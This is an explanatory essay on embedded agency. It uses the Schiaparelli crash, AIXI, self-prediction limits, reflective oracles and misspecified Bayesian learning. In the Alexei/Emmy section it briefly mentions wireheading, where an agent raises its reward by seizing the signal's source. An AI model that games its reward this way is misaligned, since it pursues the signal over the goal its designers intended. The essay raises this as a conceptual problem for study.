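# Embedded agency and the gap between map and territory

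## What does it mean for an agent to be part of the world it models?

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they try to understand and change. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Most formal theories of rational choice describe a decision-maker who stands outside the world, receives information from it and sends actions into it. An agent inside the world has to store its picture of the world, its sensor readings and its goal in physical form, and any of these can fail to match what it represents. Researchers often call the picture the map and the world the territory.

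### The Schiaparelli crash

On 19 October 2016 Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars. According to *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of ESA's inquiry, the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the craft began to swing faster than its gyroscope could measure. The gyroscope set a flag to mark that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the navigation software treated the craft as turning steadily at that limiting rate, although it was swinging back and forth. By adding up this rate over time, the software produced an estimate of the craft's orientation that was about 165 degrees off, which put it nearly upside down.

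When the radar came on, it measured the distance to the ground correctly, and the software converted that distance to height by multiplying it by the cosine of the craft's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would come out as a height of nearly −3.9 km. The braking engines were set to stop once the craft's estimated energy, a combination of height and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. The large negative height met that condition immediately. The engines fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), and the systems meant for the surface switched on. The craft was about 3.7 km up, and it hit the ground some 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres per second.

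Three things came apart in that descent:

- Model and world: the software's estimate put the craft upside down and underground.
- Sensor reading and state: the gyroscope's output sat at a ceiling while the real rate of turn rose and fell.
- Specification and intended goal: the engineers wanted a soft landing, and what they wrote down was a condition on estimated energy, which held in mid-air.

No component had failed. Tolker-Nielsen found that the gyroscope worked as built and the software met its specification. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. The landing would probably have succeeded if they had been right. These errors formed a chain, since the engine rule would have worked if the height had been correct, but such errors can also occur separately. For example, an agent with a good model and accurate sensors can still pursue a specification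 that nobody intended.

The phrase "the map is not the territory" goes back to Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer. He used it in a lecture in December 1931 and again in his 1933 book *Science and Sanity*, according to *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay on the map historian's blog Mapping as Process. His full sentence adds that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's.

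An embedded agent's map can leave things out without being wrong. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* treats a map as a summary that discards as much information as it can while keeping what is needed to answer some class of questions accurately. A builder deciding where to dig may need both a street map and a map of the water mains. Errors arise when a map is used to answer a question it doesn't cover, as when Schiaparelli's software relied on a gyroscope that had reached its measurement limit to work out which way was up.

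### Beliefs, goals and observations

The standard account of learning from evidence is Bayesian. The agent starts with a hypothesis class, meaning the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability, and a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives them before it has seen anything. Bayes' rule then fixes how those probabilities change when evidence *e* arrives:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

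On the right, P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis *h*, P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if *h* is true, and P(e) is the probability the agent assigned to the evidence overall. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did on average.

Suppose a lander is upright, but its computer gives probability 0.9 to "upside down" and 0.1 to "upright". A radar on the underside then picks up an echo from the ground, which happens 95 times in 100 if the craft is upright and once in 100 if it is upside down. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of the echo gives 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for "upright" and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "upside down", so "upright" now has a probability of about 91%. Schiaparelli's consistency checks instead treated its orientation estimate as perfect, which amounts to a prior of zero on every other orientation, and no evidence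 can raise a probability of zero. Any world missing from the hypothesis class also has a prior of zero, so many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume realizability, which means that the class includes the true world.

An agent's observation function is the rule that determines its sensor readings from the state of the world. Several states can produce the same reading. For example, a gyroscope measures rotation accurately up to its maximum rate, but gives the same reading for every faster rotation.

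Mathematical models of agents represent goals in two ways, which people often confuse. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, as the agent models it, and the agent picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. A reward signal is also a number, but the agent receives it from outside as one more input, like a score in the corner of a screen. The system's designer has to hope that this input reflects the intended goal.

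### AIXI, the clearest dualistic agent

Marcus Hutter's AIXI puts these pieces together into a complete definition of an ideal agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, which is easier to read as two:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m]\;W(x)$$

$$W(x) = \sum_{q \in Q(x)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

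- *k* is the present cycle and *m* the last one in the agent's life. In each cycle the agent sends out an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*.
- *q* is a computer program, and each program is one hypothesis about the entire environment. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It takes in *q* and the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards.
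- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) is its prior weight. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. This is Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours simple worlds.
- *x* is one complete history: everything that has happened so far, together with one possible future. *Q*(*x*) is the set of programs that reproduce it, meaning that when they receive the actions in *x* they put out exactly its observations and rewards. *W*(*x*) adds up their weights. This filter does the work of Bayes' rule. A deterministic program either reproduces the past or fails to, so evidence simply strikes programs out. Noisy worlds come in as mixtures of deterministic ones.
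- The bracket is the total reward from now until the end.
- The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses its own actions but has to average over what the environment may send back. Hutter compares this to the way a game-playing program searches through moves and replies.
- "arg max" returns the best action itself, where "max" would return its score.

For example, suppose two programs remain in the final cycle, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter one has four times the weight. Under the shorter program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives nothing. Under the longer one, left gives nothing and right gives 10. The weighted reward is 4 × 1 = 4 for left and 1 × 10 = 10 for right, so AIXI presses right, even though the program that rewards this choice is less probable.

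*From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the result that no agent can collect more expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. But AIXI is not computable. A procedure can approach AIXI's choices step by step, but nobody can tell in general when the answer has stopped changing.

This also places AIXI outside its world. The programs *q* are all computable and AIXI is not, so no program in the sum contains AIXI. Each program receives the actions as inputs, and nothing it does can alter the formula that chose them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Hutter's earlier survey describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means only that the two exchange signals. The survey imagines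 a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and a reward tied partly to its battery level. The robot's body would be part of the environment, but the formula does not allow the brain to be part of it too. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoid the ambiguity by calling such agents "decoupled", and they reserve "universe" for a hypothesis that covers both the agent and its surroundings.

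### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an agent outside the world it models with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can model the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. AIXI is the theory of agents like Alexei. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. Alexei can treat his game as a function from button presses to images and look for the best input, but Emmy has no such function. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the world that contains her, and since she will take only one action, it is hard to say what comparing it with the others means.

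Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which Emmy differs from Alexei, and they bear unequally on the three gaps.

- Emmy has no fixed channels in and out. Her sensors are objects, which dust, damage or another person can alter, and so can she. This bears most directly on the gap between reading and state. If her goal reaches her as a reward signal, it also opens the gap between specification and intended goal, since she might raise the signal by seizing its source, which the literature calls wireheading.
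- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. This is the gap between model and world.
- She can reason about herself and change herself. Her model now has to cover the modeller, and a change she makes in the hope of improvement may damage the goal she started with.
- She consists of the same stuff as everything else. Her memory, her sensors and the record of her goal are all arrangements of matter, so ordinary physical causes can disturb any of them. All three gaps depend on this.

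The four overlap, as Demski and Garrabrant say themselves: Emmy can change herself only because she has parts to change.

Agents outside their world can have these problems too. A reader commenting on the online version of *Embedded Agency* pointed out that such an agent could also find that it had described the world, or its goal, in the wrong terms. A dualistic agent with a poor hypothesis class would have a poor model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine AIXI's programmers pressing a reward button whenever they like what it does, and the button already differs from what the programmers want. But we can remove Alexei's errors by stipulating that he has a bigger head or a better scoring rule, and the theory stays coherent. We can't remove Emmy's errors by stipulating a bigger head, even in principle, because her head has to fit inside the world.

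Another objection is that AIXI is an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, which real agents approximate as well as they can. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, accepts that a theory need not be possible to run. But it argues that AIXI defines rationality in terms of an agent far larger than its environment, and that embedded agents face several problems that differ in kind from approximating AIXI's calculation. This position seems stronger, because an approximation to AIXI inherits the assumption that its own hardware lies outside the world it models, and more computing power does not remove that assumption.

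### Checking a map from the inside

The inquiry board could compare Schiaparelli's estimate with what had happened, using recorded telemetry and a NASA orbiter's photograph of a dark spot, about 15 by 40 metres, where the craft came down. The lander had access to its height only through numbers in its own memory, and it could check one number only against another. Every embedded agent is in this position. It cannot compare its map directly with the territory, because whatever it takes in from the territory becomes part of the map. The board also relied on representations, including the photograph, but it had more of them than the lander did.

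Philosophers made this point long before anyone wrote about embedded agents. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* reports an argument from Carl Hempel and Otto Neurath that we cannot get outside our beliefs to compare them with the facts, so we can know only that a proposition coheres with our other beliefs. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* adds Donald Davidson's version, that only another belief can count as a reason for a belief, and Neurath's image of knowledge as a raft that its crew may have to rebuild on the open sea. For an embedded agent, this means that it can act on an error only after the error has shown up as a disagreement between parts of its map. Some philosophers also claimed that truth itself is coherence, but embedded agents give no support to that claim, because Schiaparelli was 3.7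 km up whatever its software computed.

Schiaparelli's radar and gyroscope data failed a consistency check for more than five seconds. The designers had planned for this case but had considered only a faulty radar. Since the craft could not land without radar, the software used the radar data anyway and combined it with the orientation estimate. The radar echoes alone showed that the craft could not be upside down. The board later recommended some simple tests, such as checking that height is not negative and does not drop from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. These tests are also part of the map. Engineers load them in advance, and they can be wrong too. For example, height can correctly be negative when it is measured from a reference level rather than from the ground.

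Errors that agree with one another are worse. If the radar had failed in a way that matched the false orientation, the consistency check would have passed, and nothing in the computer's data would have indicated a problem.

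## Can an agent's model of the world contain the agent itself?

People who think an agent's model of the world can't contain the agent usually argue that an embedded agent is smaller than its world, so an accurate model of that world can't fit inside it. This conflates three arguments of different strengths, about storage, prediction and computability. Only the storage argument is about size.

### Storage

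An agent that modelled its world in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room for the rest of the world.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a related theorem that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, and for deterministic and random systems. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the classical result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. Suppose an agent consists of two bits of memory, and the rest of its world is a lamp that can be on or off. The world has eight possible states and the agent has four, so some different states of the world leave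 the agent in the same state. A second observer might tell them apart, but it could not distinguish all the states of the larger system that contains it.

The objection to the storage argument is that a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is an infinite grid of black and white cells that all follow one simple rule. A few lines of code and a starting pattern fix everything that will happen on the grid, including what an agent built from its cells will do. A description can also include itself without an infinite regress. A program can print its own code if it contains a text with a gap and an instruction to print that text with a quoted copy of the text in the gap. So an agent in the Game of Life could, in principle, store a complete and exact description of its world. Breuer's theorem allows this, although the agent might be unable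 to tell its world from another that left its memory in the same state.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe, but say it could work out the consequences only very roughly. An agent that can't work out what a hypothesis predicts can't apply Bayes' rule to it. They call uncertainty about such consequences logical uncertainty, and logical induction is one attempt to handle it. The storage argument therefore shows that an agent is limited in how much it can work out and tell apart, but it does not show that the agent's theory of the world must be wrong.

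### Prediction

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the prediction problem with a road under construction. Someone wants to map its final route, but the construction crew will see the map and build the road to contradict it, so every possible map is wrong. More paper or a shorter description wouldn't help, because the map is one of the causes of the route.

A friendlier crew might follow the map, and then any feasible map would come true. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) argues that a prediction can sometimes account for the effect of someone learning it, and cites adaptive control theory as an example. But Wolpert also proved that, even without a hostile crew, every predictor has at least one question it can't reliably answer.

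The proof in Wolpert (2007), *Physical limits of inference*, starts from the set *U* of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. When an agent considers a question and answers it, both the question and the answer are physical facts about the history *u*. Wolpert writes the agent's setup, which includes the question, as *X*(*u*), and its yes-or-no answer as *Y*(*u*). The agent can infer some quantity Γ, such as tomorrow's weather, if for each possible value γ there is a setup *x* that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, this has to hold for every history *u*:

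$$X(u)=x \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,Y(u)=\text{yes} \;\text{ exactly when }\; \Gamma(u)=\gamma\,\big]$$

This standard is generous because it counts even answers that are right by accident. Still, no agent can meet it for every quantity. Let Γ be the agent's own answer, and suppose the question is whether that answer will be "no". Answering "yes" is wrong because the answer was not "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it was.

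An agent may be unable to answer a question about the world correctly even if the question doesn't mention the agent. Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that knows the present state of everything and can calculate the future from it. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic both forwards and backwards, and the demon answers a yes-or-no question at 11 o'clock. The states of the universe at 11 in which it answers yes lead to a set of states at noon. The question is whether the universe at noon will be outside this set. If the demon answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside, so both answers are false.

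Wolpert notes that the result holds even without chaos or quantum mechanics, even for computers more powerful than any Turing machine, and even if someone has already written the correct answer into the demon's program. Each agent has some question it cannot answer reliably, but another agent could answer that question.

However, two agents can't both correctly answer every question about each other if each can be set up independently of the other. Wolpert gives the example of asking Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asking Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, they differ, so they can't both be right.

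These limits are real but narrow. For example, a lander doesn't need to predict its own verdicts to know its height. The limits matter more when other agents respond to what an agent is going to do, as in any game of strategy.

### Computability

AIXI is uncomputable, so it is missing from its own hypotheses. The difficulty comes from the ideal of choosing the best action in light of every hypothesis in a class, which usually takes more computing power than any one of those hypotheses requires. Size has little to do with it, since a robot of any size that runs an ordinary program in a computable world appears in one of AIXI's hypotheses.

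*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round *t*, or until someone defects, and to defect forever after that. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the values of *t*, the best response is a strategy of the same kind. Each player therefore gives some probability to what the other will do, which game theorists call a grain of truth. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to this class of strategies, the best response falls outside the class and this no longer holds.

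Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a harder form of realizability. Realizability may be an unrealistic assumption in ordinary machine learning, but it is usually consistent there, whereas in a game it can be self-contradictory.

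### Reflective oracles

If two players each predict the other by running the other's program, neither program ever finishes. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

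Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may have no way to compute. A query to a reflective oracle *O* concerns whether a program *T*, given the input *x*, outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. *T* may flip coins, and it may consult the same oracle. For programs that output 0 or 1, Leike and colleagues require two things:

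$$P(T \text{ outputs } 1 \text{ on } x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T \text{ outputs } 0 \text{ on } x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

When neither condition applies, either because the probability is exactly *p* or because *T* might never finish, the oracle can return 0 or 1 at random.

This randomness removes the contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle returns 1 with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require *q* = 1. When *q* is above 1/2, they require *q* = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be 1/2. A road crew that worked this way would turn left or right at random, and a map that gave each direction a probability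 of 1/2 would be correct.

An agent can use the oracle to find the probability of a rival's next move by asking whether it exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. This works even if the rival is consulting the oracle about the agent. Another program with access to the oracle can then choose a best response, so the best response belongs to the same class as the strategies it responds to. That class also contains every computable strategy, and Leike and colleagues offered it as a solution to the grain of truth problem.

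Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem. It covered players who use Thompson sampling in games whose rules they don't know. Such a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes the player explore. A Bayesian player may never learn that an action is safe, because it avoids the action forever in case it is disastrous. The 2025 paper adds the missing result for Bayesian players in a known repeated game. In both cases the players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone.

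Earlier theorems by John Nachbar had appeared to rule out any such class. They assume that every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, which only makes moves that the randomising strategy makes with at least some minimum probability. The class built on reflective oracles breaks this assumption. It includes a strategy that goes down a list of all programs, consults the oracle about a different one in each round, and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic program therefore eventually makes a move that this strategy would never make.

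Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues showed how a program can approach one through successive guesses, without knowing how close it has come. The agents still need unlimited computing power, so they know all the consequences of their beliefs and never face logical uncertainty. They must also all use the same oracle, even though many reflective oracles exist and can differ in cases the rules leave open. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for separate players but sensible for an agent predicting itself.

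### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI can be put into its own model more directly. AIXI treats its actions as inputs that need no explanation. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant, joint AIXI, that applies the universal prior to the entire history, so each program in the prior must account for the agent's actions as well as its percepts (the observations and rewards it receives). But joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in the prior, so no program there generates them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

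In one example, the agent sends out a bit and gets the same bit back as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never converges on predicting that the next reward will match the action, and the total probability it gave to the rewards so far falls towards zero. This can't happen with ordinary AIXI, because it gives the hypothesis "the reward copies the action" a fixed weight. Since the hypothesis is always right, the total can't fall below that weight. In joint AIXI, the weights also depend on how well each program predicted the actions, so a program that predicts the rewards perfectly can still lose weight.

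Normalising the prior repairs this for deterministic environments. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, so the prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Normalising scales them up to total one, so probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.25 and 0.75. The normalised prior's probability for the correct next percept tends to one in every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

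Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it, so it might learn well when it chooses its own actions. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids the difficulty, because its actions come from a process within its hypothesis class.

A self-model can also be too confident. If an agent is certain that it won't take action *A*, then P(*A*) = 0, and the probability of an outcome *B* given *A* has no value:

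$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent compares them by calculating its expected payoff conditional on taking each one, it can't already know which it will take. Taking the other bill would then have probability zero, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. The universal prior avoids the division by zero because it gives every finite history a nonzero probability.

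Meulemans and colleagues combine self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each agent forms beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent itself, and uses these beliefs to predict its percepts and its own actions. The hypothesis class includes all computable universes and satisfies the grain of truth property, so the agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to do whatever it does. It therefore cooperates, because mutual cooperation leaves it better off than mutual defection, whereas the standard choice in classical game theory is to defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always creates some link of this kind between an agent and its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter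 description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting even against a copy of the agent. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, and consistent self-prediction does not settle the question.

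### Which part of the world is the agent?

An agent that predicts its own actions may still not know which physical object it is. AIXI assumes an environment with a designated place for the agent, which physics does not provide. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes oneself. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal by Rob Bensinger in which the agent keeps what it knows by introspection separate from its hypotheses about the universe, and connects the two with a bridging hypothesis. For a robot, a hypothesis about the universe might describe the electric charge in every circuit on Earth, and a bridging hypothesis would pick out the charges that make up the image it now sees. If two identical robots stood in identical rooms, two bridging hypotheses would fit equally well, so a robot could know all the physics without knowing which robot it was.

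Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure this is the right structure. They remark that we don't imagine babies learning this way. Each hypothesis also describes the world as if from outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring placed the agent inside the computation that produces the universe. In their most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the environment. To Wyeth and Hutter, this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory. Orseau and Ring define an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer who chooses an agent and puts it into the universe. Demski and Garrabrant object that this designer stands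 outside the world, just as AIXI does.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) also places the agent inside a computation, but derives a boundary around it. The environment can run any program, and every location in it follows the same local rule. In the Game of Life, for example, the next colour of each cell depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours. An agent there would be a finite patch of cells. If outside influences can reach the patch only through its input cells, the agent is equivalent to a standard reinforcement-learning agent that observes part of a larger world and acts on it. Alexei's screen and controller are therefore a special case, which holds only while nothing enters the patch by another route.

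The patch is finite, so whatever its size, the agent can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues connect this to the big world hypothesis, which they credit to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. According to this hypothesis, the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adapting an approximate one.

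To make this precise, they define a goal called interactivity. If *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces a stretch of behaviour, interactivity is

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, can't be computed in general, so the paper uses the agent's own prediction errors instead, comparing an agent that keeps learning with one that has stopped. The paper proves that an agent seeking high interactivity does worse if it stops learning. In its experiments, a deep network with nonlinear units failed to sustain interactivity, while a deep linear network succeeded and improved with more layers.

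This is weaker support for the big world hypothesis than it may seem. The agents in the experiments observed only their own actions, so there was no outside world that could be larger than they were. Their goal also rewarded the improvement in prediction that comes from learning, which is by definition zero once learning stops. An agent with the same limited capacity but an ordinary goal, such as keeping a room warm, might need only a fixed rule. Whether it needs to keep learning depends on how much the things its model leaves out affect the room's temperature.

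## What goes wrong when the true world is in none of the agent's hypotheses?

When none of an agent's hypotheses matches the true world, the realizability assumption fails, and statisticians call the hypothesis class misspecified. Reflective oracles avoid this problem only for agents with unlimited computing power. Other agents usually work with simplified hypotheses, which are false if taken literally.

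When one of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses is true (realizability), its predictions come to match those of that hypothesis. In the long run, the things it considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. When none of its hypotheses is true (misspecification), there is still a guarantee about its predictions, but a weaker one.

### Almost as good as the best hypothesis

The guarantee concerns log loss, a standard way to score forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what then happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a probability of 1/8. The losses for a series of observations *e* add up to log₂ of 1 over the probability the forecaster gave to the entire series.

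A Bayesian agent's probability for *e* is a mixture of the probabilities under its hypotheses, weighted by their priors π(*h*). Every term in this sum is zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

$$M(e) = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,h'(e) \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,h(e)$$

Inverting both sides and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{M(e)} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{h(e)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

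The left side is the agent's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of someone who believed *h* from the start. If *h* had a prior of 1/1024, the agent loses at most 10 bits more than that person over its whole life. Over a million observations, that averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per observation.

The derivation never refers to the true world, so the bound holds for every series of data. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI need not assume that the world is computable. Its predictions do almost as well as those of any computable predictor, even if the world is uncomputable.

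But the bound only compares the agent with its own hypotheses, and all of them may be bad. Demski and Garrabrant note that the posterior can still oscillate forever, the probabilities may not match the frequencies, and the agent may be badly wrong about averages, latent variables (features of the world that it infers but never observes) and causes.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and gives each a prior of 1/2. Heads is three times as probable under the second hypothesis, and tails is three times as probable under the first. Each toss therefore moves the log-odds up or down by log 3, and after *H* heads and *T* tails the odds in favour of 75% are

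$$3^{\,H-T}$$

With a fair coin, *H* − *T* is a random walk whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, there is a 62% chance that one side leads by six or more, which makes the agent over 99.8% sure of one of its hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 is typical, and the odds in favor of one hypothesis are then a 48-digit number to one. But the walk always returns to zero eventually, and later builds up an equally large lead on the other side. So the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other, and it typically becomes more certain between switches as it sees more data.

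Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, work through a similar case with hypotheses of 20% and 80%. They find that after any number of coin tosses, there is at least a 32% chance that the agent has all but ruled out one hypothesis, although both are equally wrong.

The loss bound holds throughout, so the agent's total loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than 1 bit. But each hypothesis loses about 1.21 bits per toss on average, while always predicting 50% would lose exactly 1 bit per toss.

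The agent also can't foresee the swings. A standard theorem implies that a Bayesian's beliefs converge with probability one, so the agent is certain that its beliefs will settle, even though they never do. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) point out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that this probability comes from the agent's own prior, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence in a world that the prior leaves out.

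Adding the hypothesis "50%" to the class solves the problem for this coin, but there may be no such fix in mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. An agent that starts with a computable prior over mathematical statements and updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis to find, and its beliefs can oscillate in the same way.

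### Berk's theorem

The swings depend on a tie, because 25% and 75% are equally far from the truth. The relevant distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If outcomes *y* really follow the distribution *P*, and a forecaster uses *Q*, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the forecaster's average extra loss, in bits per observation, from using *Q* instead of *P*. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the fair coin, it is 0.21 bits for both hypotheses.

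If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.08 bits for the 75% hypothesis and 0.40 bits for the 25% hypothesis. By the law of large numbers, the log-odds grow by an average of about 0.32 bits per toss, which is the difference between the two divergences. After 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 75% are typically around 3.5 billion to one, so the agent is nearly certain of the better hypothesis even though it is also false.

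Berk's theorem (1966) generalises this. Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Learning can take much longer than it would if one of the hypotheses were true. In Grünwald and van Ommen's coin example, the agent considers two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, the agent still favours the 20% hypothesis after 50 tosses in about 10% of cases. If it landed heads 80% of the time, this would happen in about 2 cases in 100,000.

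Even when the theorem applies, the closest hypothesis is only the best predictor of the observations, and it can mislead the agent about other things:

- **Latent variables.** Suppose a scale adds 20 grams to everything, and all of the agent's hypotheses say that the scale is accurate. The closest one can predict every reading perfectly and still be wrong about every weight.
- **Causes.** An agent whose hypotheses include umbrellas and wet streets but not rain can predict one from the other very well. It may then try to dry the streets by banning umbrellas.
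- **The value of actions.** Suppose that each run of a machine earns 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs 5,000, so that the average run loses 4. Hypothesis A puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 and is otherwise correct. Hypothesis B is right about accidents, but gives a 53% chance of heads to a fair coin that someone tosses during each run. A's divergence is 0.0020 bits per run and B's is 0.0026, so the posterior settles on A. According to A, the average run earns 0.5, and the agent keeps the machine running.

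The last case shows why a model that predicts well can still lead the agent to act badly. Log loss weights every observation equally, whether it concerns a coin or a disaster, so a small gain in predicting something irrelevant can outweigh an error about something that determines what the agent should do.

### When the posterior misses the closest hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen also show that the posterior can stay away from the closest hypothesis for a long time, even in ordinary linear regression. Their main experiment has 50 input variables. In half the data points, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. In the other half, all inputs and the outcome are exactly zero. Under each hypothesis, the outcome is a weighted sum of the first *p* inputs, for some *p* from 0 to 50, plus noise that is equally large for every data point.

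The class contains the correct rule, with the right four weights. Its only error concerns the noise, which is absent from half the data. Yet the posterior moved to hypotheses with far too many inputs, even though the zero points lie exactly on the line that the agent should find. Up to about 100 data points, the squared error of the posterior's predictions was about three times that of the closest hypothesis, and the agent was overconfident about its accuracy.

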